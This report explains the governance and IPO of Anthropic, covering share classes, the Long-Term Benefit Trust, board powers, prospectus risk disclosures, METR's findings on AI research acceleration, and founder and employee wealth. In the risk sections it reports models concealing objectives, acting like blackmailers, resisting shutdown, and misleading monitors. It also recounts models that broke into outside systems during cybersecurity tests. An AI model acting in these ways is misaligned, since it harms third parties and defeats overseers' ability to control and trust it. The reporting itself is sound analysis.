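### The five classes of shares

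| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share, 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
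| F | The founders' company (one share) | General matters, including the other directors, 50.1% of the total | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Only Class A shares trade on Nasdaq. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that adding the founders' 50.1% to the trust's four board seats would be misleading, because they are powers over different decisions. The founders have no vote on the trust's directors, and general shareholder matters are decided without the trust.

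### If every public shareholder votes against the founders

Suppose an investor nominates someone to replace Daniela Amodei on the board, and every shareholder except the founders supports the change. For round numbers, assume there are 9 billion Class A shares and the founders own 1.7 billion of them. The Class F share always has 50.1% of the total vote, so here it has about 9.04 billion votes.

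The other shareholders cast 7.3 billion votes against Daniela Amodei. The founders cast 1.7 billion votes for her with their Class A shares and 9.04 billion with the Class F share, so she keeps her seat with about 60% of the vote. Even if the founders' Class A shares had also counted against her, she would have won by 50.1% to 49.9%.

Selling more stock to the public would not change this. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would then carry 10.04 billion votes. The prospectus, quoted by Lichtenberg, warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote.

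There are some exceptions. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, generally gives a class of shareholders its own vote on a charter change that would specifically harm that class's rights. Public shareholders can also sue over false statements in the prospectus, and they get the deciding vote if the founders can't agree.

### How the founders decide, and what happens when they leave

The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority, so while all seven remain, Dario Amodei needs the support of at least three others.

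If no majority agrees, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders vote 60% to 40% for a proposal, the Class F votes also split 60% to 40%, and the proposal passes.

The Class F share disappears once the number of founders remaining at the company has been below three for 90 days. Until then, departures would leave control with fewer people. With five founders remaining, three could direct 50.1% of the vote, and with three remaining, two could do so.

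Each founder can give away 98% of their stock and still have a say over the Class F share, Lichtenberg reports. All seven have pledged to give away 80%. At the current number of shares, that would leave them with about 2.5% of Anthropic and the same 50.1% of the vote.

After the Class F share is gone, public shareholders would elect the directors whom the founders now choose, but could not replace all of those directors at once. The board would be split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once used such boards to resist hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director each year. The trust would still choose a majority of the board. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterward.

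### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic created the trust because it thought ordinary corporate governance was poorly suited to a technology that might become extremely powerful. Under the plan, people with no financial stake in the company would gain the power, over time, to elect most of its directors. The lawyers who helped design the trust described this plan in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

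The trust has five seats, and four had occupants in October 2026, according to Lichtenberg:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was previously a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine, who once advised Senator John McCain, heads a think tank on national security called the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June.
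- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, with no involvement from shareholders or the public. The founders helped select the original trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier says this could help preserve Anthropic's mission but also raises questions about the trustees' independence. He calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

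Anthropic announced that Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, who had served since the trust's founding, left when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined. By October, Cuéllar was no longer a trustee either. One-year terms make it easy to bring in new expertise, but a trustee who expects to need colleagues' votes the next year may be less willing to start a dispute.

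Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The October trustees are strong on the last three, but none is known mainly for AI safety research. This supports Mowshowitz's view that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can hire advisers, but if those advisers disagreed with Anthropic's own researchers, the trustees would still have to judge whom to believe.

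Four days before the public filing, Anthropic had not disclosed the trust's terms, according to a Wall Street Journal report published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Anthropic had also not published a separate voting agreement involving the trust, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. That agreement might have limited whom the trust could appoint.

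### If the trust and the founders disagree

If the founders wanted to release a new Claude model that the trustees thought was too dangerous, the trustees could not order Anthropic to stop, because the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. Anthropic has said it expects the trust to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions and deal with longer-term matters, such as making sure that executives have reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

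The trustees' main power is over the board. If the four directors they chose agree with them, those directors can outvote the other three and tell management not to release the model. If the directors refuse, the trust can replace them. The board can also dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has acknowledged that the trust could remove him this way, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*.

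The founders could not respond by voting out the trust's directors. They elect the other three directors, so they could keep Dario Amodei on the board, but he would no longer run the company.

| Decision | Who has the power |
|---|---|
| Remove one of the trust's four directors | The trust |
| Remove one of the other three directors | The founders, through the Class F share |
| Dismiss the chief executive | A majority of the board |
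| Sell the whole company | The board and the founders must both agree |
| Change the trust's powers | The trust must consent, or the founders and employees can overrule it together |

Delaware law requires the board to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it, so the trust's four directors could block a sale, and the founders could vote it down. Public shareholders could not force a sale even if all of them wanted one. Before the IPO, Anthropic also had to notify the trust in advance of certain other actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, a requirement loops thinks was meant to give the trust's directors time to object.

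The most important limit on the trust is in the last row of the table. Mowshowitz found in the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees have a say through their Class E stock, which Popular AI says carries votes on specified protections. The founders' 50.1% is not enough by itself, so employees can protect the trust by withholding their support.

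In the earlier charter, which Anthropic adopted in September, loops found no way for shareholders to cancel the trust's special stock without the trust's consent. But Anthropic had designed the trust from the start so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it, and loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement contained the procedure for doing so.

The events at OpenAI in November 2023 suggest how such a dispute might go. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees threatened to resign, investors pressed the board to reinstate him, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic's employees could also threaten to resign, but they would have a formal vote as well.

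This could be a useful check, because employees know the models better than any trustee and might side with the trust if they thought the founders were being reckless. But employees' options and stock awards were worth $232.5 billion at the offer price, and a decision to hold back a profitable model could reduce that. Trustees who expected to lose the employees' vote might decide not to act.

### An empty seat on the board

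The trust also needs to fill all four of its seats to have a majority. In early October it had only three directors on the board, according to loops: the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former Trump White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since a resignation in May. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom private investors had elected.

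With six directors, the board could split three to three. Under the September charter, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have decided a tied vote on releasing a model. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but the motion would still have failed without a fourth vote.

The trust could fix this by appointing someone, and loops urged it to. A majority that takes months to assemble would be too late to settle a dispute over a model a week away from release.

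### Controlled-company status

Nasdaq normally requires most of a listed company's directors to be independent, and requires the company to leave executives' pay and the choice of board candidates to those independent directors. It exempts a "controlled company" from these rules, meaning one in which a single person, group or other company has more than half of the votes for electing directors. The idea is that a controlling shareholder can already choose the board, so independent committees would add little. Controlled companies still need an independent audit committee to oversee their accounts.

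KSL reports that the trust's power over the board gives Anthropic this status. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee, which proposes the directors who oversee her and her brother. The usual rules would bar her from the committee because she is an executive.

The exemption matters less than it would at most companies because the trust makes the final choice for its four seats. Hastings is the lead independent director. In October, the board's safety and risk committee, which deals most directly with dangerous models, consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust chose. The exemption still removes one of the few protections that public shareholders would otherwise get from the exchange.

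### What the directors owe the public

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Courts give them wide freedom to decide how, so they can usually justify a costly safety measure by arguing that an accident would hurt the business more.

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. If the board delayed a model and lost $10 billion of revenue, it could defend the decision as a reasonable balance between shareholders' returns and public safety, without having to show that the delay would eventually make shareholders richer.

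The duty does much less to force the board to be careful. Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the three interests. Someone harmed by a Claude model could not sue under this duty, but might be able to sue Anthropic under other laws, such as those on negligence.

Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed company who want to sue must also own, alone or together, at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the closing price on 3 December, $2 million worth of Anthropic stock was about 16,500 shares, while 2% of the company was worth about $32 billion. Many fund managers could so bring a case, but few small investors could do it alone.

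Such a suit would be difficult to win. Under Delaware law, directors meet the duty if their decision was informed and free of conflicts of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. A board that read the safety reports, discussed them and released the model anyway would probably meet that standard. Delaware also lets companies protect directors from damages for most mistakes of this kind, so a successful suit would more likely lead to a court order than a payment.

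Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and its courts have rarely had to decide whether a board properly balanced profit against other interests. Anthropic's expected value made it the most valuable company of this type in the world, according to KSL. If shareholders sue its directors for giving too much weight to either safety or profit, the case could settle questions that smaller companies never brought to court.

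### Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI

Many technology founders control their companies with a minority of the shares. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX have supervoting shares, which carry more votes than those the public buys. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

In one respect, Anthropic's founders have more durable control than founders who rely on shares with extra votes, because their control does not depend on how many Class A shares they own. Suppose a founder of another company owns 10% of it in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share, which gives the founder about 53% of the votes. If the founder gives away four-fifths of those shares and they become ordinary ones, the founder's vote falls to about 17%. Anthropic's founders could give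 away the same proportion of their shares and keep 50.1% of the votes.

In other respects the founders have less power than Zuckerberg or Musk. No single founder can direct the Class F share while all seven remain, and none of them can dismiss the trust's directors. The New York Times has a somewhat similar arrangement. A family trust elects most of its board, but unlike Anthropic's trustees, the family owns part of the business.

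The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has more formal power over OpenAI than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic. It controls OpenAI's commercial arm, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI agreed to these powers in a memorandum with California's attorney general.

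Anthropic's prospectus is less specific about who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule leaving that decision to the board. An executive could therefore release a model before the directors took a position, although they could still intervene afterward.

OpenAI's arrangement has its own weakness, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The foundation owns 26% of the business. Ellen Aprill, an emerita law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of Anthropic's original trustees, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and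 attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

Compared with their counterparts at OpenAI, Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company's profits but have less power to stop a release. It is hard to say which arrangement would work better in an emergency, because OpenAI adopted its current rules after its 2023 crisis and Anthropic's trust has had no comparable public test.

### Protection from investors, or from everyone?

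Anthropic's defenders argue that ordinary shareholders could punish it for being careful. Testing a model for another three months costs revenue immediately, and though it may prevent an accident, no one could prove that the accident would have happened. An investor who planned to sell within a year would have little reason to accept the delay. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", KSL reports.

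Ritter's data gives some support to investing in founder-controlled companies. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over the three years after their IPOs, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of promising companies can demand more votes because investors are eager to buy the stock, so the votes may have had little to do with the returns. Three years is also too short to show what happens when shareholders cannot remove a founder who makes bad decisions.

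Critics object that shareholders supply the money but cannot correct Anthropic's managers. Some public officials have demanded stronger shareholder rights. The founders also have more influence than their own shares give them, because Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo.

Others doubt that a trust can protect a company's mission at all. In a paper described by Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School counted only three for-profit companies with guardians who can override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's accused its parent, Unilever, of dismissing the ice cream maker's chief executive for supporting its political activism, and OpenAI's board lost its fight over Altman. Three companies are too few to establish a rule, and Anthropic's trust has a power over the board that public shareholders cannot take away.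 Still, the two earlier cases are a warning that guardians with legal authority can lose to people with more practical power.

Mowshowitz's reading is more worrying for people who care about safety than for those who care about shareholder rights. The structure protects the founders well against investors who want faster profits, but it protects the public less well against founders who want to move too fast, because the trust can stop them only if enough employees allow it. People who trust the founders' judgment may see this as a sensible safeguard against a mistaken or captured trust, while those who don't will see that the founders have a way around the trust that is supposed to check them.

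Anthropic's share classes do not protect it from financial pressure. The company depends on new models for most of its revenue. If the trust's directors held back a new model for several months, shareholders could not vote them out, but Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers. It might then have to sell more stock, and investors with no power over its board could refuse to buy.

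## What investors were told about the dangers of AI

Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and said that this concern exists even "within our organization". Over the next two weeks it rewrote one of its warnings twice. In the final version, it said that it had reached a threshold in its own safety policy.

### Ninety-three pages of risk factors

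A prospectus must list the main risks of buying the shares. Anthropic's list fills 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the list's 69,800 words with 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum.

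Many of these pages cover ordinary subjects such as competition and keeping staff. The unusual ones cover misaligned models, which behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic warned that such models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also said that AI models, including its own, have shown behavior resembling blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown.

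Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing part of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to detect misalignment, for example by overlooking a fault when testing its successor.

Some of the warnings describe events that have already happened. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Mills reported that Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. But in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted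 evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The two accounts are compatible, since a model can do serious harm while trying only to finish its assignment.

Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so if the damage exceeded Anthropic's assets and insurance, the victims would bear the remaining losses.

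Caution can also hurt Anthropic's business, and it already has. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to let the military use it for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned investors that, whatever the result, the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases.

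### Using Claude to build the next Claude

Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's business plan as depending on using Claude to help build its successors, so that each model speeds up work on the next. Six weeks before the filing, Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that this process could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI, and that developers should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

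The company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company does not think it is close to having. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress. For example, a test score that used to rise by 10 points a year would have to rise by 20.

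Anthropic can meet the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling of the pace. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than more staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce still greater acceleration.

### Three versions of one warning

| Filed | On recognizing faster progress | On the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic might recognize it only afterward | No warning that it was close |
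| 2 November | This had already happened in the past | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 10 November | Same as on 2 November | Anthropic had met it |

Rijo noticed the new wording about the threshold in the amendment of 2 November. Eight days later, in the amendment that gave the first price range, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

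A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be right, because the safety documentation was about one model and the prospectus was about where the research was heading.

A good argument for acting on expectations is that test scores improve only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for the scores will take precautions too late. But outsiders cannot check an expectation as they can check a score, and Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

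### What METR measured

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published two reports on the subject on 5 November. Its researchers had spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. On standard benchmark tests, the company appeared to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

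METR was confident that growth in computing power for training did not explain the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

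The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the researchers analyze the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. It is also based on tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on less clearly defined work may be slower.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the reports. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, since faster rivals are part of the danger, but investors and the public received METR's conclusion without most of that evidence.

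Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed results. Cotra also estimated how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled. In a simplified version of the calculation:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, two in total.
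2. To reach four units while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three.
3. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments. If the two matter equally and the experiments get no more computing power, tripling the output takes nine times as much research work, because the square root of nine is three.

Cotra's own range was four to nine times, which rises to about ten because discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. Anthropic employees have informally reported a speedup of about twelve times. If these figures are roughly right, AI is doing far more of the research than "twice as fast" suggests, and Anthropic is warning about something fairly close when it says this work could become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control."

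### The August report

METR's other report examined the public risk report that Anthropic published in August, while the company's confidential draft was with the SEC. Anthropic wrote there that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still called it "plausible" that the real figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

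The estimates are so uncertain that the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial. But a reader told that the figure is "not yet" two might imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would not guess that Anthropic thought it might already have passed the threshold.

METR's criticism was limited. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. Anthropic had also given METR the private version of the report, which outsiders needed to make the comparison. Investors learned of the problem 13 days before the pricing.

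### Would Anthropic slow down alone?

Reaching the threshold does not commit Anthropic to stop. Under the safety policy, according to Zinner, the company instead plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or models. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings, and aims to find more ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. In the prospectus, the company wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

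The policy has a second, more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote in the policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus in the same way, as saying that Anthropic will let independent evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic's legal duties as a public benefit corporation leave the board free to decide whether to slow down alone.

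Anthropic has a serious argument for this position. If it stopped for six months and OpenAI did not, the most powerful models would still appear, and Anthropic would have less influence over how developers handle them. It could also lose much of its revenue to rivals with newer models. But every developer can make the same argument, and if each waits for the others to stop, the least cautious one sets the pace for all of them.

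Anthropic sometimes chooses not to release a model. In August it said it had no plan to release an internal system called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than its best public model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It was not slowing development in general. These decisions are evidence that the company will give up some revenue for safety, but investors and the public have no rule for predicting when it will do so again.

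### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the dangers of AI in its prospectus, mentioning existential risk only briefly and mostly treating alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Mowshowitz says this is because Anthropic wants a grand mission but also wants to sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, a complaint that shareholders might share.

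The phrase "catastrophic or existential risks" doesn't indicate how likely those risks are, but Anthropic's leaders have given estimates elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, put it at more than 10% within a decade but called the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

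The main reply is that few companies warn of anything comparable. Mills called Anthropic the first in modern history to go to such "existential extremes" in an IPO. A prospectus also carries legal liability, as The State of AI pointed out, whereas Anthropic's earlier warnings did it little harm and helped its reputation as the careful AI company.

Liability also gives companies a reason to warn about everything. Specific warnings help them defend themselves in court, and the law that protects listed companies from many lawsuits over their forecasts does not apply to IPOs. The 69,800 words are therefore weak evidence of candor. The accounts of the break-ins and the blackmail-like behavior are better evidence, because they describe embarrassing things Anthropic's own models did.

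Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second kind of prospectus for them. This criticism would apply to even the frankest prospectus, because the existing kind deals with losses to shareholders. A risk that most people would consider intolerable can reduce what a share is worth to an investor by only a moderate amount. Someone who would pay $83 for a share if there were no catastrophic risk should still pay about $75 if there is a 10% chance of losing everything, or $62 if the chance is 25%. Anthropic's shares fell further than that between their first-day high and their low on 24 November.

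On the evidence, Anthropic told investors what kinds of harm its models might cause and gave real examples, but it was much less clear about how likely its leaders think the worst outcomes are and what it would give up to prevent them.

### The unreleased models

Five days after trading began, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies and whether to train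 new ones at all, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". It said it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

Investors already knew about "Model 2" from August, and the prospectus warns about models that conceal their objectives. The new information was how many employees were worried and how seriously they were considering an end to public releases. The article mostly describes the two companies together, so it is hard to tell which test results were Anthropic's.

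The article came out at 5:45 a.m. New York time on 24 November, the day Anthropic's shares first fell below $83. It may have contributed to that fall, but the shares soon recovered.

### Did Anthropic have to disclose more?

American securities law requires a prospectus to include the information specified in the SEC's rules, such as the main risks and any known trend likely to affect revenue. The prospectus must also include any other material fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. The company can leave out other information, even if investors would like to know it. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event is uncertain, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

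Anthropic's ability to release its next models clearly meets that test, because most of its revenue comes from new models. If the company had concluded by 18 November, when its registration took effect, that it probably could not release its next models, it would almost certainly have had to disclose this. Mills's sources describe a debate, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

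A company does not normally have to report that some employees disagree with management about the dangers, but it may have to disclose the facts behind their fears. If a model had already escaped its controls in an internal test, warning only that models might do so could mislead investors. The federal appeals court for the western states let investors sue Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 for describing data problems as possibilities when they had already occurred. On 2 November Anthropic added that it had already failed to recognize an acceleration in time, apparently to avoid the same mistake.

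The forecasts behind the threshold decision are a weaker basis for a lawsuit, because companies generally don't have to publish their internal projections. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the forecasts.

Investors who sued over the prospectus would also need to have lost money. The law caps the purchase price used to calculate their loss at the $83 offer price, and the shares were well above that on 3 December. For now, only people who sold below $83 could claim much.

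Nasdaq expects listed companies to announce material news promptly, with some exceptions, but no rule requires them to publish ongoing reports on internal safety debates. Anthropic's first annual report is due by the end of March 2027 and must include updated risk factors. By then the company should know more about whether the acceleration it expected in November has happened.

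## The fortunes made, and the promises to give them away

At the offer price, Anthropic's seven co-founders each owned almost $20 billion of its stock, and its employees held options and stock awards worth $232.5 billion. The founders have pledged 80% of their stock to charity, which is the largest of the promises but is not legally binding. About half of the employees have pledged some of theirs, and the company has put another 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit. Most of these people cannot sell or donate much before the spring of 2027.

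### What the founders own

The founders' stakes are almost identical. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put them at about 240 million shares each before the offering. Each founder sold 3.4 million shares in the IPO and still has about 237 million, which were worth $19.7 billion at $83 a share and $28.7 billion at the 3 December close of $121.04.

The sale also brought each founder about $280 million in cash, before tax. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) objects that they sold after heavy demand had raised the offer price, while most of the public had to pay more on the exchange. But everyone who sells in an IPO gets the offer price, and each founder's block would have brought nearly $130 million more at the 3 December price. The founders sold only about 1.4% of their stock, so their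 fortunes still depend almost entirely on the share price.

One director, Chris Liddell, bought 60,240 shares at the offer price, for almost exactly $5 million. Anthropic's eight officers and directors must report their trades, and by 26 November none had reported selling on the market.

### The $44 million average

In *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, Fore (2026) divided the employees' stock among 5,300 people and got an average of about $44 million each. A few very large holdings can produce such an average. If nine out of ten employees had $5 million each and the other had $395 million, the average would be $44 million, but nobody would have close to that amount.

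*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports estimates by Hill.com which suggest that employees' holdings of Anthropic stock are similarly uneven. Nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, up to 2,800 had more than $10 million, and 600 early employees had more than $100 million. CNBC counted at least 400 in the last group. On Hill.com's figures, the median employee has about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The 2,500 or so employees with less than $10 million together hold at most $25 billion, about a ninth of the total.

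The average also leaves out shares that employees already own outright, and the total presumably includes options held by former employees.

### From paper wealth to cash

Employees earn, or vest, their stock gradually, often over four years, and usually lose the unvested part if they leave. The US taxes stock awards as ordinary pay when employees receive the shares. At the top rates, federal and California taxes together take about half.

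Suppose an employee has awards for 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million at the offer price, and half have vested. About half of those 50,000 shares go to tax, leaving 25,000. If the employee could sell 10% of those on the first day, that would be 2,500 shares, worth about $243,000 at the closing price, or about 3% of the $8.3 million.

A falling share price can make things worse, because the tax depends on what the shares were worth when the employee received them. Someone who received shares at $97 and could sell only after they had fallen to $82 would still owe tax on $97. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in the chip maker Cerebras had fallen sharply in the six months after its IPO, which hurt employees who had kept theirs.

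Some Anthropic employees sold part of their stock privately before the listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

### The lock-up, step by step

The lock-up covers about 15.5 billion shares, including shares that could be issued through options, awards and convertible notes. Under the terms in the prospectus, they are released in stages. The share counts below come mostly from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), but the founders' figures are calculated from their holdings.

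| Date | What comes out of lock-up | Maximum number of shares |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 10% of the stock of employees and other insiders, except the founders | 315 million |
| 15 December | Class A and Class N shares | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Class A and Class N shares | 303 million |
| 19 January | Class A and Class N shares | 353 million |
| 2 February | Class A and Class N shares | 353 million |
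| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | Includes another 35% of employees' stock | 1.7 billion |
| By about 17 May | The rest for most holders, in stages | |
| About 17 May | 29% of the founders' stock | About 480 million |
| By 18 November 2027 | The rest of the founders' stock | About 1.2 billion |

The last release for most holders could come sooner if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results early enough. The founders' last release could come after the third-quarter results.

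Employees who aren't officers or directors don't have to report their trades, so outsiders can't tell how many used the first-day window. They could not all have sold at the opening price of $111.50, because the 315 million shares were more than twice the number that changed hands in the first minute.

The number of tradable shares could rise from 1.13 billion to about 2.75 billion by 2 February. MarketWatch warned on 20 November that this could push the price down. The shares have risen a long way since, but no more have come out of lock-up, so the warning is untested. Index funds may absorb the December release, which is slightly smaller than Intropic's highest estimate of what they will buy by the end of the year. Another billion shares follow in January and early February. Holders may keep their shares, though, and a large part of the locked stock belongs to Amazon and Google, which have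 business reasons to stay invested.

### What the early investors made

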